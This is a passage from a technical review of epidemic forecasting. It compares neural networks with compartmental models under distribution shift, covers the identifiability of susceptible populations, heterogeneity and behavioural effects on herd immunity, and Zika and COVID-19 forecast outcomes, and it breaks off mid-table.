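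Wang and colleagues fit the compartmental models with a procedure they call AutoODE. It starts with random parameters and random initial values for the hidden compartments, including S. It then runs the equations forward, compares the result with the reported counts and adjusts the parameters and initial values to reduce the error. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

| Model | Infections, 13–19 July | Infections, 23–29 August | Infections, 6–12 September | Deaths, July | Deaths, August | Deaths, September |
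|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 8,379 | 559 | 775 | 257 | 30 | 33 |
| Seq2Seq | 5,172 | 781 | 728 | 99 | 40 | 35 |
| Transformer | 8,225 | 1,282 | 1,301 | 2,546 | 46 | 41 |
| Neural ODE | 7,283 | 682 | 858 | 173 | 43 | 35 |
| GCN | 6,843 | 1,066 | 1,605 | 266 | 55 | 44 |
| GAT | 4,155 | 1,003 | 1,065 | 153 | 51 | 40 |
| SuEIR | 1,746 | 639 | 888 | 136 | 39 | 47 |
| ST-SuEIR | 818 | 514 | 600 | 109 | 41 | 39 |

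ST-SuEIR had the lowest error for infections and removals in every week. Its lead was very large in July but much smaller later. In August, the fully connected network's error was within 9% of ST-SuEIR's and lower than SuEIR's. In September, three networks had lower error than SuEIR. For deaths, a network had the lowest error in each of the three weeks, and in September three networks had lower error than both compartmental models.

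Wang and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results mainly to distribution shift. The July errors fit that explanation because daily US cases were higher then than at any earlier point in the pandemic. By late August, the training data included the July surge. But the networks also had only three months of data in July, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of distribution shift from that of limited data. It also covers only three weeks and does not include a last-value baseline.

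### Controlled tests

Wang and colleagues used simulated data to isolate the effect of each shift, since they could change one thing at a time. They tested four of the networks: the fully connected network, Seq2Seq, the transformer and the neural ODE.

Networks were trained on 2,000 sine curves to predict the next 30 steps from the previous 30. Adding 1 to every value in the test curves left their shape unchanged but raised the errors about a hundredfold, to slightly more than the shift itself.

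A forecaster can easily fix this failure by subtracting the average of the input from every value and adding it back to the forecast. The network then receives identical inputs for the shifted and unshifted curves. In their COVID-19 comparison, Wang and colleagues had already trained the networks on daily rather than cumulative cases, partly to keep the training and test values in a similar range.

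A change in parameters is harder to remove than a difference in the range of the data. Wang and colleagues simulated 6,000 series from each of three systems: a Lotka–Volterra model of interacting species, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell and an SEIR epidemic, which is an SIR model with an incubation period. They rescaled the data so that training and test values covered the same range, and tested four neural networks on parameters outside the training range. For the SEIR epidemic, they trained on transmission rates from 0.45 to 0.9 and tested on rates from 0.3 to 0.45. In a separate test, they changed the number of people infected at the start. The table gives the root mean square error, with the range across the four networks. Errors can be compared only within a row.

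| What changed | Networks, inside training range | Networks, outside | AutoODE, inside | AutoODE, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve moved up by 1 | 0.009–0.016 | 1.09–1.55 | not tested | not tested |
| Lotka–Volterra carrying capacity | 0.050–0.091 | 0.196–0.231 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo speed parameter | 0.057–0.163 | 0.402–0.738 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| SEIR transmission rate | 1.04–1.25 | 3.20–4.23 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
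| SEIR initial infections | 1.82–2.58 | 5.82–7.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Inside the training range, the best neural network matched AutoODE on the species and nerve-cell models. Outside that range, the neural networks' errors on the epidemic were roughly three to four times as large, while AutoODE's errors hardly changed.

However, AutoODE had a large advantage. Wang and colleagues gave it the exact equations that had generated the data, and it estimated new parameters for every test series, so it did not depend on a training range. The networks had to apply what they had learned from other series. The test shows how much it helps to know the true equations, which nobody knows for a real epidemic. The COVID-19 results, where SuEIR sometimes lost to the networks, are a better guide to how an approximate model performs.

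### What a perfect fit does not guarantee

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that more data of the same kind cannot always solve this problem. They studied systems that can settle into more than one long-run pattern, depending on where they start. Each pattern is called an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. For example, a ball on a surface with two valleys comes to rest in one valley or the other.

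Suppose a model learns from data in one basin only. Let f be the true rule, which gives the system's rate of change in every state x. To construct a wrong model that fits the data perfectly, choose a region inside the unseen basin and a smooth function Λ that is 1 in the core of the region and 0 everywhere outside it. Then define

g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x) × (s(x) − f(x))

where s is a different rule that pulls the system towards a new resting point. Wherever there are data, Λ is 0 and g equals f. In the core of the chosen region, g follows s and is wrong. The new resting point can be anywhere in the core, so there are infinitely many such models. Collecting more data from the same basin, removing all noise or changing the error measure does not help, because f and g produce identical data there.

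The theorem assumes that the system has several attractors and that the model can represent any smooth rule. An SIR model with births and fixed parameters has only one attractor when R0 is above 1, so any outbreak eventually settles at the same endemic level. Göring and colleagues regard systems with one attractor as the easy case because a single long record is enough to show their long-run behaviour, but the first wave of a new disease happens before the system settles.

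The construction of g also works for any region outside the data. If past epidemics never took S below 0.7, a flexible model can match the infection term βSI exactly above 0.7 and take any value below it. The same is true for values of β that never occurred.

A second theorem shows how built-in structure removes the ambiguity for methods such as SINDy, which uses regression to select, from a list of candidate terms, the few that reproduce the data. If the list contains the right terms, one trajectory is usually enough to determine the equations everywhere. In the SIR model, data with S between 1 and 0.7 determine the coefficient of S × I, and the same coefficient applies when S is 0.2.

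An exception occurs when the data satisfy an exact algebraic relation among the listed terms, because several combinations then fit equally well. In the SIR model, for example, S + I + R always equals 1, so a list containing 1, S, I and R gives no unique fit until the modeller removes one of them.

This theorem assumes noise-free measurements of every variable, including S in an epidemic, and a list containing the correct terms. Göring and colleagues showed that SINDy can fail outside the training data if the list is missing one term, and they note that it fails on many real datasets from complex systems.

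Neither theorem implies that a trained network must fail, since the true rule is also among the models that fit the training data perfectly. Experiments can test whether training finds it. Göring and colleagues trained three types of model 50 times each on one basin of the Duffing oscillator, a standard system with two basins. All three types failed in the other basin, even with more data from the first. The same types learned the whole system when trained on data from both basins, so they had enough capacity.

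Göring and colleagues then took networks that had learned both basins and continued to train them on one. Errors in that basin stayed almost the same, while errors in the other rose about 20-fold. The experiments did not include epidemic models, but if those behave the same way, a forecaster who keeps retraining a network on only the latest waves could erase what it learned from earlier, different ones.

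### Forecasting across a tipping point

One kind of tipping point occurs when a slow change in a parameter pushes a system into a qualitatively different pattern of behaviour. In an SIR model with births, this happens when R0 passes 1, below which the disease dies out and above which it persists. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, report forecasts across such points without retraining on data from the other side.

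Their starting point was a type of model that learns many related systems at once, such as the same equations with different parameter values. Every system shares one set of network weights, and a number l, which the model learns for each system, adjusts them:

weights = shared weights + l × adjustment weights

After training, l often tracks the parameter that differs between the systems, so a forecaster could in principle predict how a new system behaves by setting l to a value beyond the training range. This usually failed, and Trede and colleagues identified two causes that they could fix.

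One problem was that l adjusted almost every weight, whereas a real parameter usually affects only a few interactions. In the SIR equations, for example, β appears only in the infection term. The unnecessary adjustments do little harm within the training range, but their effect grows in proportion to l and can eventually make the model predict tipping points that do not exist. Trede and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most of the adjustment weights towards zero, and limited the number of independent ways in which the weights can vary.

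The other problem was that a single number, l, controlled both where the system settles and how quickly it moves towards or away from that point. Real systems do not tie the two together. If R0 rises from 2 to 4 in an SIR model with births, the epidemic's initial growth rate triples, while the susceptible fraction at which the disease settles halves. Trede and colleagues replaced l with two numbers, one for each property, and called this feature splitting.

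They tested the changes on simulated data from two systems:

- **The Lorenz system**, a simplified model of atmospheric convection. The models trained on 16 parameter values at which the system settles to a fixed point. With the constraints on the adjustment weights, they reproduced the chaotic behaviour that appears at higher values. Without the constraints, they failed at the transition.
- **The Selkov model**, which describes oscillations in a cell's metabolism. The models trained on values of 0.8 to 1.1 for one parameter, where the system comes to rest. With feature splitting, they correctly predicted that oscillations would start below that range, and that they would stop again at still lower values.

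Neither change was enough for both systems. Feature splitting prevented failure in the Selkov model, but not on its own in the Lorenz system.

The forecaster also has to know the new parameter value. Trede and colleagues fitted a simple curve that relates the learned numbers to the true parameter, then used it to find the numbers for an unseen value. This step requires the true parameters, although training does not. A forecaster can therefore use the method to project what would happen if β rose by half, but not to predict when β will rise or by how much. They list the SIR model among the systems that suit their assumptions but did not test it. Their data were also free of the reporting errors and hidden variables that complicate epidemic surveillance.

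### Can black boxes extrapolate?

A good fit to past data does not guarantee good forecasts outside the range of that data. The theory does not support the common, stronger claim that black boxes (flexible models with no built-in equations) cannot extrapolate, and some do so successfully.

The clearest example comes from *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), which describes a transformer with only 8,304 trainable parameters and no special constraints. It learned the logistic map:

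next x = r × x × (1 − x)

This equation also describes an infection that leaves no immunity and from which everyone recovers after one time step, where x is the infected share and r is R0. The transformer was trained only on values of r from 2 to 3, where x settles to a constant. At higher values of r, it correctly produced oscillations that repeat every 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on up to 128, followed by chaos. The spacing between these changes matched the theoretical constant to within 0.0005.

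The conditions favoured the transformer because it received r as an input, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters broke the link between r and the training series. The training data also covered every possible starting value of x, so only r was outside the training range. An epidemic forecaster rarely knows R0 in advance and may have no data from a population with the current level of immunity. The evidence on what these networks learn is also mixed. The paper cites other experiments in which transformers failed to predict an unseen collapse, and Durstewitz and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they knew of no transformer that could reconstruct a system's long-run behaviour.

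Broader training data can turn extrapolation into interpolation. Göring and colleagues' networks succeeded once they had data from both basins, and simulations can supply examples missing from historical data. *Panda* (2025) describes a network trained on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems derived from 129 known ones. It forecasts systems outside its training data without retraining. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) reports a model that learned to predict three kinds of tipping point, including the kind that occurs in the SIR model at R0 = 1. It also performed competitively on a kind missing from its training data, in which a parameter changes too quickly for the system to keep up.

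A successful forecast of an unfamiliar system does not prove that a network has learned how such systems work. In *Context parroting* (2025), a method that copies patterns from earlier in the same series forecast chaotic systems more accurately than five leading pre-trained models. Copying works when a system revisits its past states, but an epidemic in a population with a new level of immunity may not do so. The amount of data also matters. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) shows successful reconstructions of unfamiliar systems from 2,000 observations each, which would take about 38 years to collect through weekly surveillance.

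The COVID-19 forecasts by Lu and colleagues suggest that models do not always fail when conditions change. Their language model, based on Qwen3-14B and fine-tuned on data up to May 2021, forecast the direction of hospital admissions in five categories through five variant periods. Its accuracy was 59% in the period that included Delta and 71% during the first Omicron wave, even though Omicron escaped much of the existing immunity. Accuracy fell to 43% when BA.5 arrived and was 46% in the next period. These results are less reliable because the general text first used to train Qwen3-14B may have included accounts of these waves.

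Updating the model's weights during the forecast period raised the BA.5 figure only to 46%. With fixed weights and a record of its own recent errors and of outcomes in similar states, the model reached 56%. Those outcomes came from places where BA.5 was already spreading, so they gave information about current immunity that the fine-tuning data could not.

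## Can a compartmental model tell how many people are still susceptible?

A forecaster using a compartmental model has to supply a starting value for S, the number of susceptible people. This is easy for a new disease, because almost everyone is susceptible. After infections and vaccination campaigns, the forecaster has to estimate S together with R0 and the reporting rate, and case counts alone cannot determine all three.

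### Two epidemics with the same case curve

Two hypothetical populations each have a million people. In population A, everyone is susceptible, R0 is 1.5, and health services record half of all infections. In population B, half the people are already immune, R0 is 3, and health services record every infection. The outbreak begins with 200 infectious people in A and 100 in B, so each starts with 100 recorded cases.

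| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible at the start | 100% | 50% |
| R0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 100% |
| Re at the start | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Share who catch the disease | 58% | 29% |
| Share who become reported cases | 29% | 29% |
| Re if a variant escapes all prior immunity | 1.5 | 3 |

The two reported curves are identical throughout. Each reported case in A represents two infections, but A also has twice as many susceptible people, so each reported case corresponds to the same proportional drop in susceptible people in both places.

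As long as nothing else changes, a forecaster who confuses A with B will still predict the reported cases correctly, including the peak. A 20% cut in contacts would not reveal the mistake, because it would lower Re to 1.2 in both populations. But suppose a variant that escapes all existing immunity, and is otherwise just as contagious, takes over early in the wave. A has almost no immunity to escape, so its Re stays at 1.5, and with a five-day infectious period cases double every seven days. In B, Re rises to 3 and cases double in less than two days. The variant would go on to infect 58% of A and 94% of B.

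Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, proved the general rule for the SIR model with a known recovery rate. Two epidemics that start with the same number of reported infections have identical reported curves if, and only if, they agree on two quantities:

R0 ÷ reporting rate, and R0 × starting value of S

In the example these are 3 and 1.5 for both populations. The case curve therefore supplies two equations for three unknowns, and knowing any one of the three fixes the other two. The rule also shows what happens if a modeller ignores prior immunity. An epidemic with an R0 of 1.9, 30% prior immunity and 40% reporting has the same reported curve as one with an R0 of 1.33, no prior immunity and 28% reporting. (The paper gives 1.14 and 24% for the second epidemic, but those values do not satisfy its own rule.)

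Early in an outbreak, the data contain even less information about how many people are still susceptible. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* explains that reported cases grow at the rate β − γ whatever the reporting rate is. The reporting rate can therefore be estimated only after the depletion of susceptible people has begun to slow the growth, and that slowing is hard to see at first. When reported cases reach 1% of population A, 2% have caught the disease, and the daily growth rate has fallen only from 10% to 9.4%.

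Waning immunity adds another ambiguity. Bergström and colleagues cite an earlier result that the SIR model cannot be distinguished from a version with temporary immunity using only the number of infectious people.

### Data that can separate them

An antibody survey would immediately distinguish A from B if everyone who was immune tested positive. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks in a population of 10,000, with an R0 of 1.9, 30% prior immunity and 40% reporting. Testing 1,000 people for immunity beforehand gave an average R0 estimate of 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Surveying 1,000 people at the peak to find what share of current infections had been reported gave an average of 1.82, but with a standard deviation of 0.29 because few people are infectious at any one time. Both tests assumed a constant reporting rate and used data from the whole epidemic, so they do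 not show how well a survey would work for a forecaster while cases are still rising.

Real antibody surveys are less clear, because antibodies fade. *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* reports that the share of blood donors in Manaus who tested positive had fallen to 25.8% by October 2020, but estimates that three-quarters of people there had been infected. To correct for fading, the researchers assumed that people lose detectable antibodies at an exponentially declining rate after recovery, and chose the rate that implied the fewest new infections in July and August. The corrected figure therefore depends partly on an assumption about the course of the epidemic.

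The same problem appeared in Belo Horizonte, where 12.8% of blood donors tested positive in December 2020, but *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology* gives a corrected estimate of 20.6% infected. It also appeared in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where *Contribution of infection and vaccination to population-level seroprevalence through two COVID waves* reports that surveys of at least 20,000 people found antibodies in 31.5% after the first wave and 22.9% about six months later.

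Most COVID-19 vaccines used in Europe produce antibodies only to the virus's spike protein, so laboratories detect past infection by looking for antibodies to another protein, the nucleocapsid. In *Nationwide population-based infection- and vaccine-induced SARS-CoV-2 antibody seroprevalence in Germany*, this antibody test was positive for only 47.4% of the 774 participants who reported previously testing positive for the virus. If 10% of people in a survey test positive for these antibodies, this detection rate and the test's false-positive rate of 0.7% imply that about 20% have been infected. Uncertainty in the detection rate alone gives a range of 18–23%.

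Even a perfect estimate of past infections would not give S. *COVID-19 seroprevalence cohort survey among health care workers and their household members*, a study in Kinshasa, concluded that having antibodies was a very poor predictor of protection against infection, so counting everyone who tests positive as immune could make the estimate of S too low. A survey can also make the estimate too high. Suppose half of the immune people in population B no longer test positive but are still protected. The survey would put S at 0.75, and the case curve would then imply an R0 of 2 and a reporting rate of 67%. The forecaster would expect the escape variant to raise Re to 2, when it would actually reach 3.

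Many countries count vaccine doses accurately, but a model has to turn doses into protection. In *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*, Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024) fed the national vaccination database into their model by age group. To limit the number of parameters, they assumed that one dose was enough, that it worked immediately and that its protection against critical illness was permanent. They also assumed that recovered people had perfect immunity. Dose records also don't usually show who had already been infected. If 60% of people are vaccinated, 50% have recovered and both groups are fully protected, the immune share could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. It is 80% if vaccination and infection are independent. With an R0 of 3, Re would be 1.2 at 60% immunity and zero at 100%.

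For measles before vaccination, birth records make it possible to tell how many people are still susceptible, as in the TSIR model. They help much less with a respiratory virus that reinfects people every few years, because births then contribute little to the change in the number of susceptible people.

The age at which people catch a disease also helps show how many are still susceptible. If people catch an endemic disease at about age 5 and live to 75, the susceptible people are mainly children under 5, who make up about one-fifteenth of the population. Re averages 1 in the long run, so R0 must be about 15. This reasoning fails for a new disease, which people of all ages catch at once, and vaccination changes the age pattern.

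Age can still help to separate infection from vaccination. *Post-Omicron SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in Sierra Leone* used a test that could not distinguish the two, so it extrapolated from children under 10 and had to assume that differences in exposure between age groups had stayed constant. *Characterization of the SARS-CoV-2 antibody landscape in Norway* found that by late summer 2022 children's immunity came mostly from a first infection with Omicron, while adults had often been both vaccinated and infected, a difference that a single value of S would hide.

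### Why uneven contact lowers the threshold

The formula 1 − 1/R0 assumes that immunity is spread evenly, but an epidemic tends to immunise people with many contacts first, and these people would also have infected the most others.

*The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) divides a population into six age groups, with contact rates from a survey. In each group, half the people have a normal number of contacts, a quarter have half as many and a quarter have twice as many. A person with twice the contacts is twice as likely to be infected and infects twice as many people, so contributes four times as much to transmission. Without the age groups, the most active quarter would account for 64% of R0. If R0 is 2.5, immunity in that quarter alone would bring Re down to 0.9, whereas evenly spread immunity would have to cover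 60% of people to bring Re down to 1.

An epidemic also infects less active people, so the actual reduction in the threshold is smaller. To find the threshold, Britton and colleagues simulated an epidemic to its end with all contacts reduced by the same factor, then restored normal contacts and checked whether a second epidemic could grow. The threshold is the smallest share infected in the first epidemic that prevents a second.

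| Differences included | Threshold at R0 = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Age | 55.8% |
| Activity | 46.3% |
| Age and activity | 43.0% |

In the last case, 72% of the most active people aged 20–39 had been infected, against 27% of the least active. Britton and colleagues call 43% an illustration, not a best estimate, because they chose the activity levels arbitrarily. *Key Questions for Modelling COVID-19 Exit Strategies* (2020) also states that uneven contact lowers the threshold, but that the size of the effect for COVID-19 was unknown.

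Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, tried to measure it. They showed that for a common type of variation in susceptibility (a gamma distribution), the relation Re = R0 × S becomes

Re = R0 × S^λ

and the threshold becomes 1 − (1/R0)^(1/λ). The exponent λ, which they call the immunity factor, is 1 when everyone is alike and rises with the variation between people. It also rises if the most susceptible people are the most infectious.

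Tkachenko and colleagues estimated a value of 4.5 for New York City's first wave, or 4.1 after correcting for changes in mobility. A comparison across US states gave 5.3. They argue that the long-term value is only about 2, because much of the variation in social activity is temporary. Someone who goes to several parties in March is likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on that month, but may stay at home in June while others go out. The epidemic removes the people who were most active in March from the susceptible population, but the protection fades as other people become more active. Tkachenko and colleagues call this temporary protection transient collective immunity.

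| λ | Source of the value | Threshold at R0 = 2.5 | Re when 30% have been infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone alike | 60% | 1.75 |
| 2 | Long-term estimate | 37% | 1.2 |
| 4 | First wave, spring 2020 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 20 | Superspreading statistics | under 5% | near 0 |

About 30% of New Yorkers had been infected by early June 2020, according to an estimate based on deaths. On these figures, Re in the city was well below 1 that summer but would have risen above 1 as social patterns changed, even with no new variant and no loss of individual immunity. In one simulation, people's activity levels changed over about 150 days, but there were no lasting differences between people. A second and third wave followed the first, and the epidemic stopped close to the ordinary herd immunity threshold of 60%.

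The last row explains some of the very low thresholds published in 2020. A few people cause most COVID-19 transmission, and if a permanent trait caused this and also made them more likely to be infected, λ would be about 20. Tkachenko and colleagues reject that assumption because superspreading often comes from a single event, such as someone attending a large gathering when they are most infectious. They also argue that two other 2020 studies assumed much more variation than contact data support.

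Their own first-wave values have a different problem. They measured the fall in Re in New York while stay-at-home orders were in force, and mobility data do not record masks or physical distance. In the comparison across states, the fitted line puts Re at only 54% of R0 in a state where nobody has been infected. Immunity cannot explain that reduction, so behaviour must have caused much of the decline.

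### When falling contact looks like immunity

Precautions slow an epidemic without lowering S. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) models them by dividing the transmission rate by 1 + a × (infectious share), where a larger a means a more cautious population. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and a is 150. When 1% of people are infectious, the divisor is 2.5 and Re is about 1, so cases level off with nearly everyone still susceptible. Fitting a standard SIR model to the same plateau would give an estimate of 0.4 for S. If people then resumed their normal contacts, Re would return to almost 2.5.

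Precautions can even produce repeated waves, as infections rise, people become cautious, infections fall, and people relax again. *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory* (2025) models people responding to past infections while the number of susceptible people stays constant. Studies of this kind commonly find that a delayed response can sustain waves without seasons, births or waning immunity. A rise and fall in cases is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the number of susceptible people has fallen.

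Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, measured the bias this causes. They fitted compartmental models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. One model had a constant transmission rate. In the others it fell as deaths rose, for example as

β(t) = β₀ × e^(−ζ × current daily deaths)

where ζ is the strength of the response. The version that combined two such formulas fitted better in 18 of the 20 places, all except Iowa and New York. Its R0 estimates were higher in all 20, by a median of 1.26, while its estimates of the share eventually infected were lower by a median of 3 percentage points.

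Both biases arise because deaths rose quickly and then declined slowly. A model with constant transmission can end the wave only by depleting the susceptible population, so the fitted R0 is a moderate compromise between the fast rise and the slow fall. In a model with precautions, R0 can be high and transmission can fall later. When Pant and colleagues generated artificial data from a model with precautions, the constant-transmission model again underestimated R0 and overestimated the share infected, so reporting problems were not the cause. They also proved that precautions of this kind never increase the share infected if R0 is the same, but the two models estimated different values of R0 from the real data.

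But in their behavioural models, the response depends only on current deaths, so transmission returns to its original level as deaths fall, and the epidemic cannot end until S is at or below 1/R0. With an R0 of 2.5, at least 60% of people must eventually be infected. Tkachenko and colleagues estimated that about 13% of people in Chicago had been infected by early June 2020, after deaths there had begun to fall. Precautions that last after deaths decline could explain such a low figure, but these models do not include them. *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (2025) reviews models that could include them by dividing each compartment according to whether people take precautions and letting peer pressure and fatigue move people between groups.

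Models that represent behaviour differently can fit the same death data but give different estimates of R0, the virus's basic reproduction number. In *Comparative Evaluation of Behavioral-Epidemic Models Using COVID-19 Data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani compared three models in nine places during the first wave. One used mobile-phone mobility data, one moved susceptible people into a cautious compartment, and one reduced transmission as reported deaths rose. Their R0 estimates for London were 2.54, 2.77 and 2.38. For Santiago they were 4.20, 1.87 and 1.77, and the 90% interval of the first estimate, 3.96–4.42, does not overlap the other two. Each interval measures the uncertainty within one model and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of model.

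External data on behaviour can also mislead. Mobility in Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, dropped in early 2020 in response to global emergency measures. The mobility-based model therefore estimated that Re was below 1 in March or April, although cases and deaths later rose.

In *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2026) try to estimate behaviour and unreported infections together, using COVID-19 data from Montréal and Miami. Their model multiplies the transmission rate by 1 − a, where a is an "alarm" level between 0 and 1 that rises with recent reported cases and deaths. A separate parameter gives the probability that health services detect an infection, and antibody surveys can supply a prior for it. They keep this probability constant over periods of six to ten weeks to make the model easier to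 identify. When they also let the alarm depend on hospital admissions, the model could not estimate the separate effects of cases, deaths and admissions because the three were so closely correlated.

### Can anyone forecast the turning point?

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody can calculate precisely when a growing epidemic will peak. Their model adds a compartment for people in lockdown. Susceptible people enter it at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they do essential work or stop complying. Few people had been infected at the time, so the solution they fitted leaves out depletion, and only the lockdown can end the growth. Cases eventually decline if

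R0 × p/(p + q) < 1

If a lockdown slows an epidemic without stopping its growth, the epidemic settles into slower exponential growth until susceptible people run out. The curve also bends when a lockdown does stop growth, so a slowdown does not show that a peak is coming.

The table shows how small a difference in p separates the two outcomes. The other parameters are fixed at the values Castro and colleagues chose for a simulated epidemic (β = 0.425, q = 0.062 and a removal rate of 0.021 per day).

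| Share leaving lockdown per day (p) | Daily growth rate after 18 days | Peak, days after lockdown begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.0% | 54 |
| 0.2% | 12.2% | 62 |
| 0.3% | 12.4% | 87 |
| 0.7% | 13.2% | none from lockdown |

After 18 days, a forecaster would need to measure the growth rate to within a fraction of a percentage point to know which row applies. Spain reached that point on 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to then and found a 26% probability that the measures would produce a peak at all. The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast was based on measures that had since changed.

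The forecast was still uncertain after the peak. A fit to data up to 9 May gave a range of about three months, centred on the end of October, for when confirmed active cases would fall below 1,000.

Castro and colleagues say better data are necessary but not sufficient. They fitted the model to error-free simulated data from the growth phase and still obtained a wide range of forecasts. The simulated lockdown was too weak to stop the epidemic, yet the fit gave a 3% probability that it would succeed. Using more days of data did not always narrow the range of forecasts.

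If the equations were exactly right and the measurements exact, small differences in the growth rate would still identify p. But the fitting method has to allow for noise, and the prior that Castro and colleagues chose keeps the assumed error at roughly 3% a day even when the data have none. Their result is better read as showing how quickly small errors grow, and surveillance data usually contain errors much larger than 3%.

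Other kinds of data can help more than additional case counts. Castro and colleagues suggest that mobile-phone locations could provide an estimate of p, though they caution that a measured rate may not be the right value for a simplified model. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* gives an example from the 2015–16 Zika epidemic in Brazil. Estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. The researchers could narrow them earlier because mosquito numbers fall sharply from May, so the turning point had probably come before then.

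Seasonal knowledge of this sort is not enough to predict how large an epidemic will be. Drake (2005), in *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics*, cites meningitis outbreaks whose timing is highly predictable from seasonal winds but whose final size is not. Drake argues that forecasts of case numbers for diseases that spread directly between people may never be as precise as planners want, however good the information. An antibody survey can narrow the range of values for S today, but the size of the wave also depends on chance and on decisions people have not yet made.

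## How did forecasts fare when immunity shifted in real epidemics?

The Zika epidemic of 2015–17 in Latin America ended much as compartmental models had projected, although nobody knew how many people were immune. Mosquitoes spread the virus, and infection during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. Almost everyone in the region was susceptible when Zika arrived around 2013. Reported cases fell sharply in 2017, and health agencies and vaccine developers needed to know whether cases would rise again.

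O'Reilly, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting the end of the Zika virus epidemic in Latin America*, modelled 90 large cities and islands in 35 countries and linked the cities by travel. Their model divided each population into susceptible, pre-infectious, infectious and recovered people, assumed lifelong immunity, and varied the transmission rate with local mosquito conditions. Because surveillance missed most infections and its quality kept changing, they fitted the model to the date of each country's peak and whether its annual incidence exceeded 1 case per 100,000, rather than to weekly counts. They then compared simulated infections with reported cases, which implied an average reporting rate of 3.9%.

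R0 averaged 1.81 in the fitted model, and transmission in 2016 and 2017 depleted the susceptible population in most cities. For 2018, the model projected fewer than 20 reported cases in most places. The main exceptions were French Guiana, with 694 (interval 148–1,773), and Brazil, with 143 (29–360). These projections correspond to about 1,900 infections in French Guiana and 20,000 in Brazil, given the model's reporting rates of 37% and 0.7%.

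The forecast was right that Zika cases would decline. *Leveraging multiple data types to estimate the size of the Zika epidemic* confirms that countries reported substantially fewer cases in 2018 and 2019. It is less certain that the model was right about immunity being the cause. Its peak dates were statistically consistent with reported peaks in only 11 countries, and it put Colombia's peak six months too early and Peru's nine months too early. Dengue and chikungunya, which the same mosquitoes carry, also declined in Brazil, so O’Reilly and colleagues could not rule out weather, mosquito numbers or cross-immunity between the viruses as causes.

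Antibody surveys support the immunity explanation in some places. *High Zika Virus Seroprevalence in Salvador, Northeastern Brazil* fitted a transmission model to both case reports and a survey and estimated an R0 of 2.1, which implies a herd immunity threshold of 52%. According to *Possible Emergence of Zika Virus of African Lineage in Brazil*, 63–73% of people in one north-eastern city had been exposed to the virus by the end of 2015. But the same paper describes smaller waves elsewhere in Brazil in 2017 and 2018, and *Assessing vulnerability for future Zika virus outbreaks using seroprevalence data* rated 58% of 119 surveyed locations as at high risk of another outbreak. O'Reilly and colleagues had warned that smaller towns outside their model might still have many susceptible people. They also declined to project when Zika would return because surveys showed very uneven exposure within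 cities, though an earlier model had suggested 25–30 years.

### COVID-19 in spring 2020

When COVID-19 arrived, forecasters knew S almost exactly, because nearly everyone was susceptible, but they did not know how much people would reduce their contacts. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* reports that most early forecasts came from SEIR models, which generally projected that, unless governments intervened, nearly everyone would catch the virus and millions would die in the United States and Europe. With an R0 of 2.5, an uninterrupted wave infects 89% of people. If 0.7% of infections were fatal, that would mean about 2 million deaths in a country of 330 million.

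These scenario projections assumed no precautions. In reality, contacts fell, and the first wave began to decline while most people were still susceptible.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, rejected SEIR models for this reason. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that IHME objected to their assumption of random mixing, which leaves out distancing and changes in behaviour. IHME's first model, in use from 25 March to 29 April 2020, had no transmission equation at all. It assumed that cumulative deaths in each place would follow an S-shaped curve, which *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey* sets out in a form equivalent to

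D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the eventual number of deaths, β is the day of the peak and α controls how steeply deaths rise. The error function, erf, climbs smoothly from −1 to 1. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve:

daily deaths = (pα/√π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

This curve is a symmetric bell, so the forecast decline mirrors the rise. Its growth rate is −2α²(t − β), which falls by the same amount every day and keeps falling after the peak. With α = 0.1, daily deaths double every 2.5 days two weeks before the peak, roughly the pace of a fast early outbreak. They halve every 2.5 days two weeks after the peak, and every 1.2 days four weeks after it.

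If distancing holds Re at 0.8 and the infectious period is five days, infections fall by about 4% a day and halve every 17 days. Deaths follow after a delay.

| Days after the peak | Daily deaths, bell curve | Daily deaths, Re held at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
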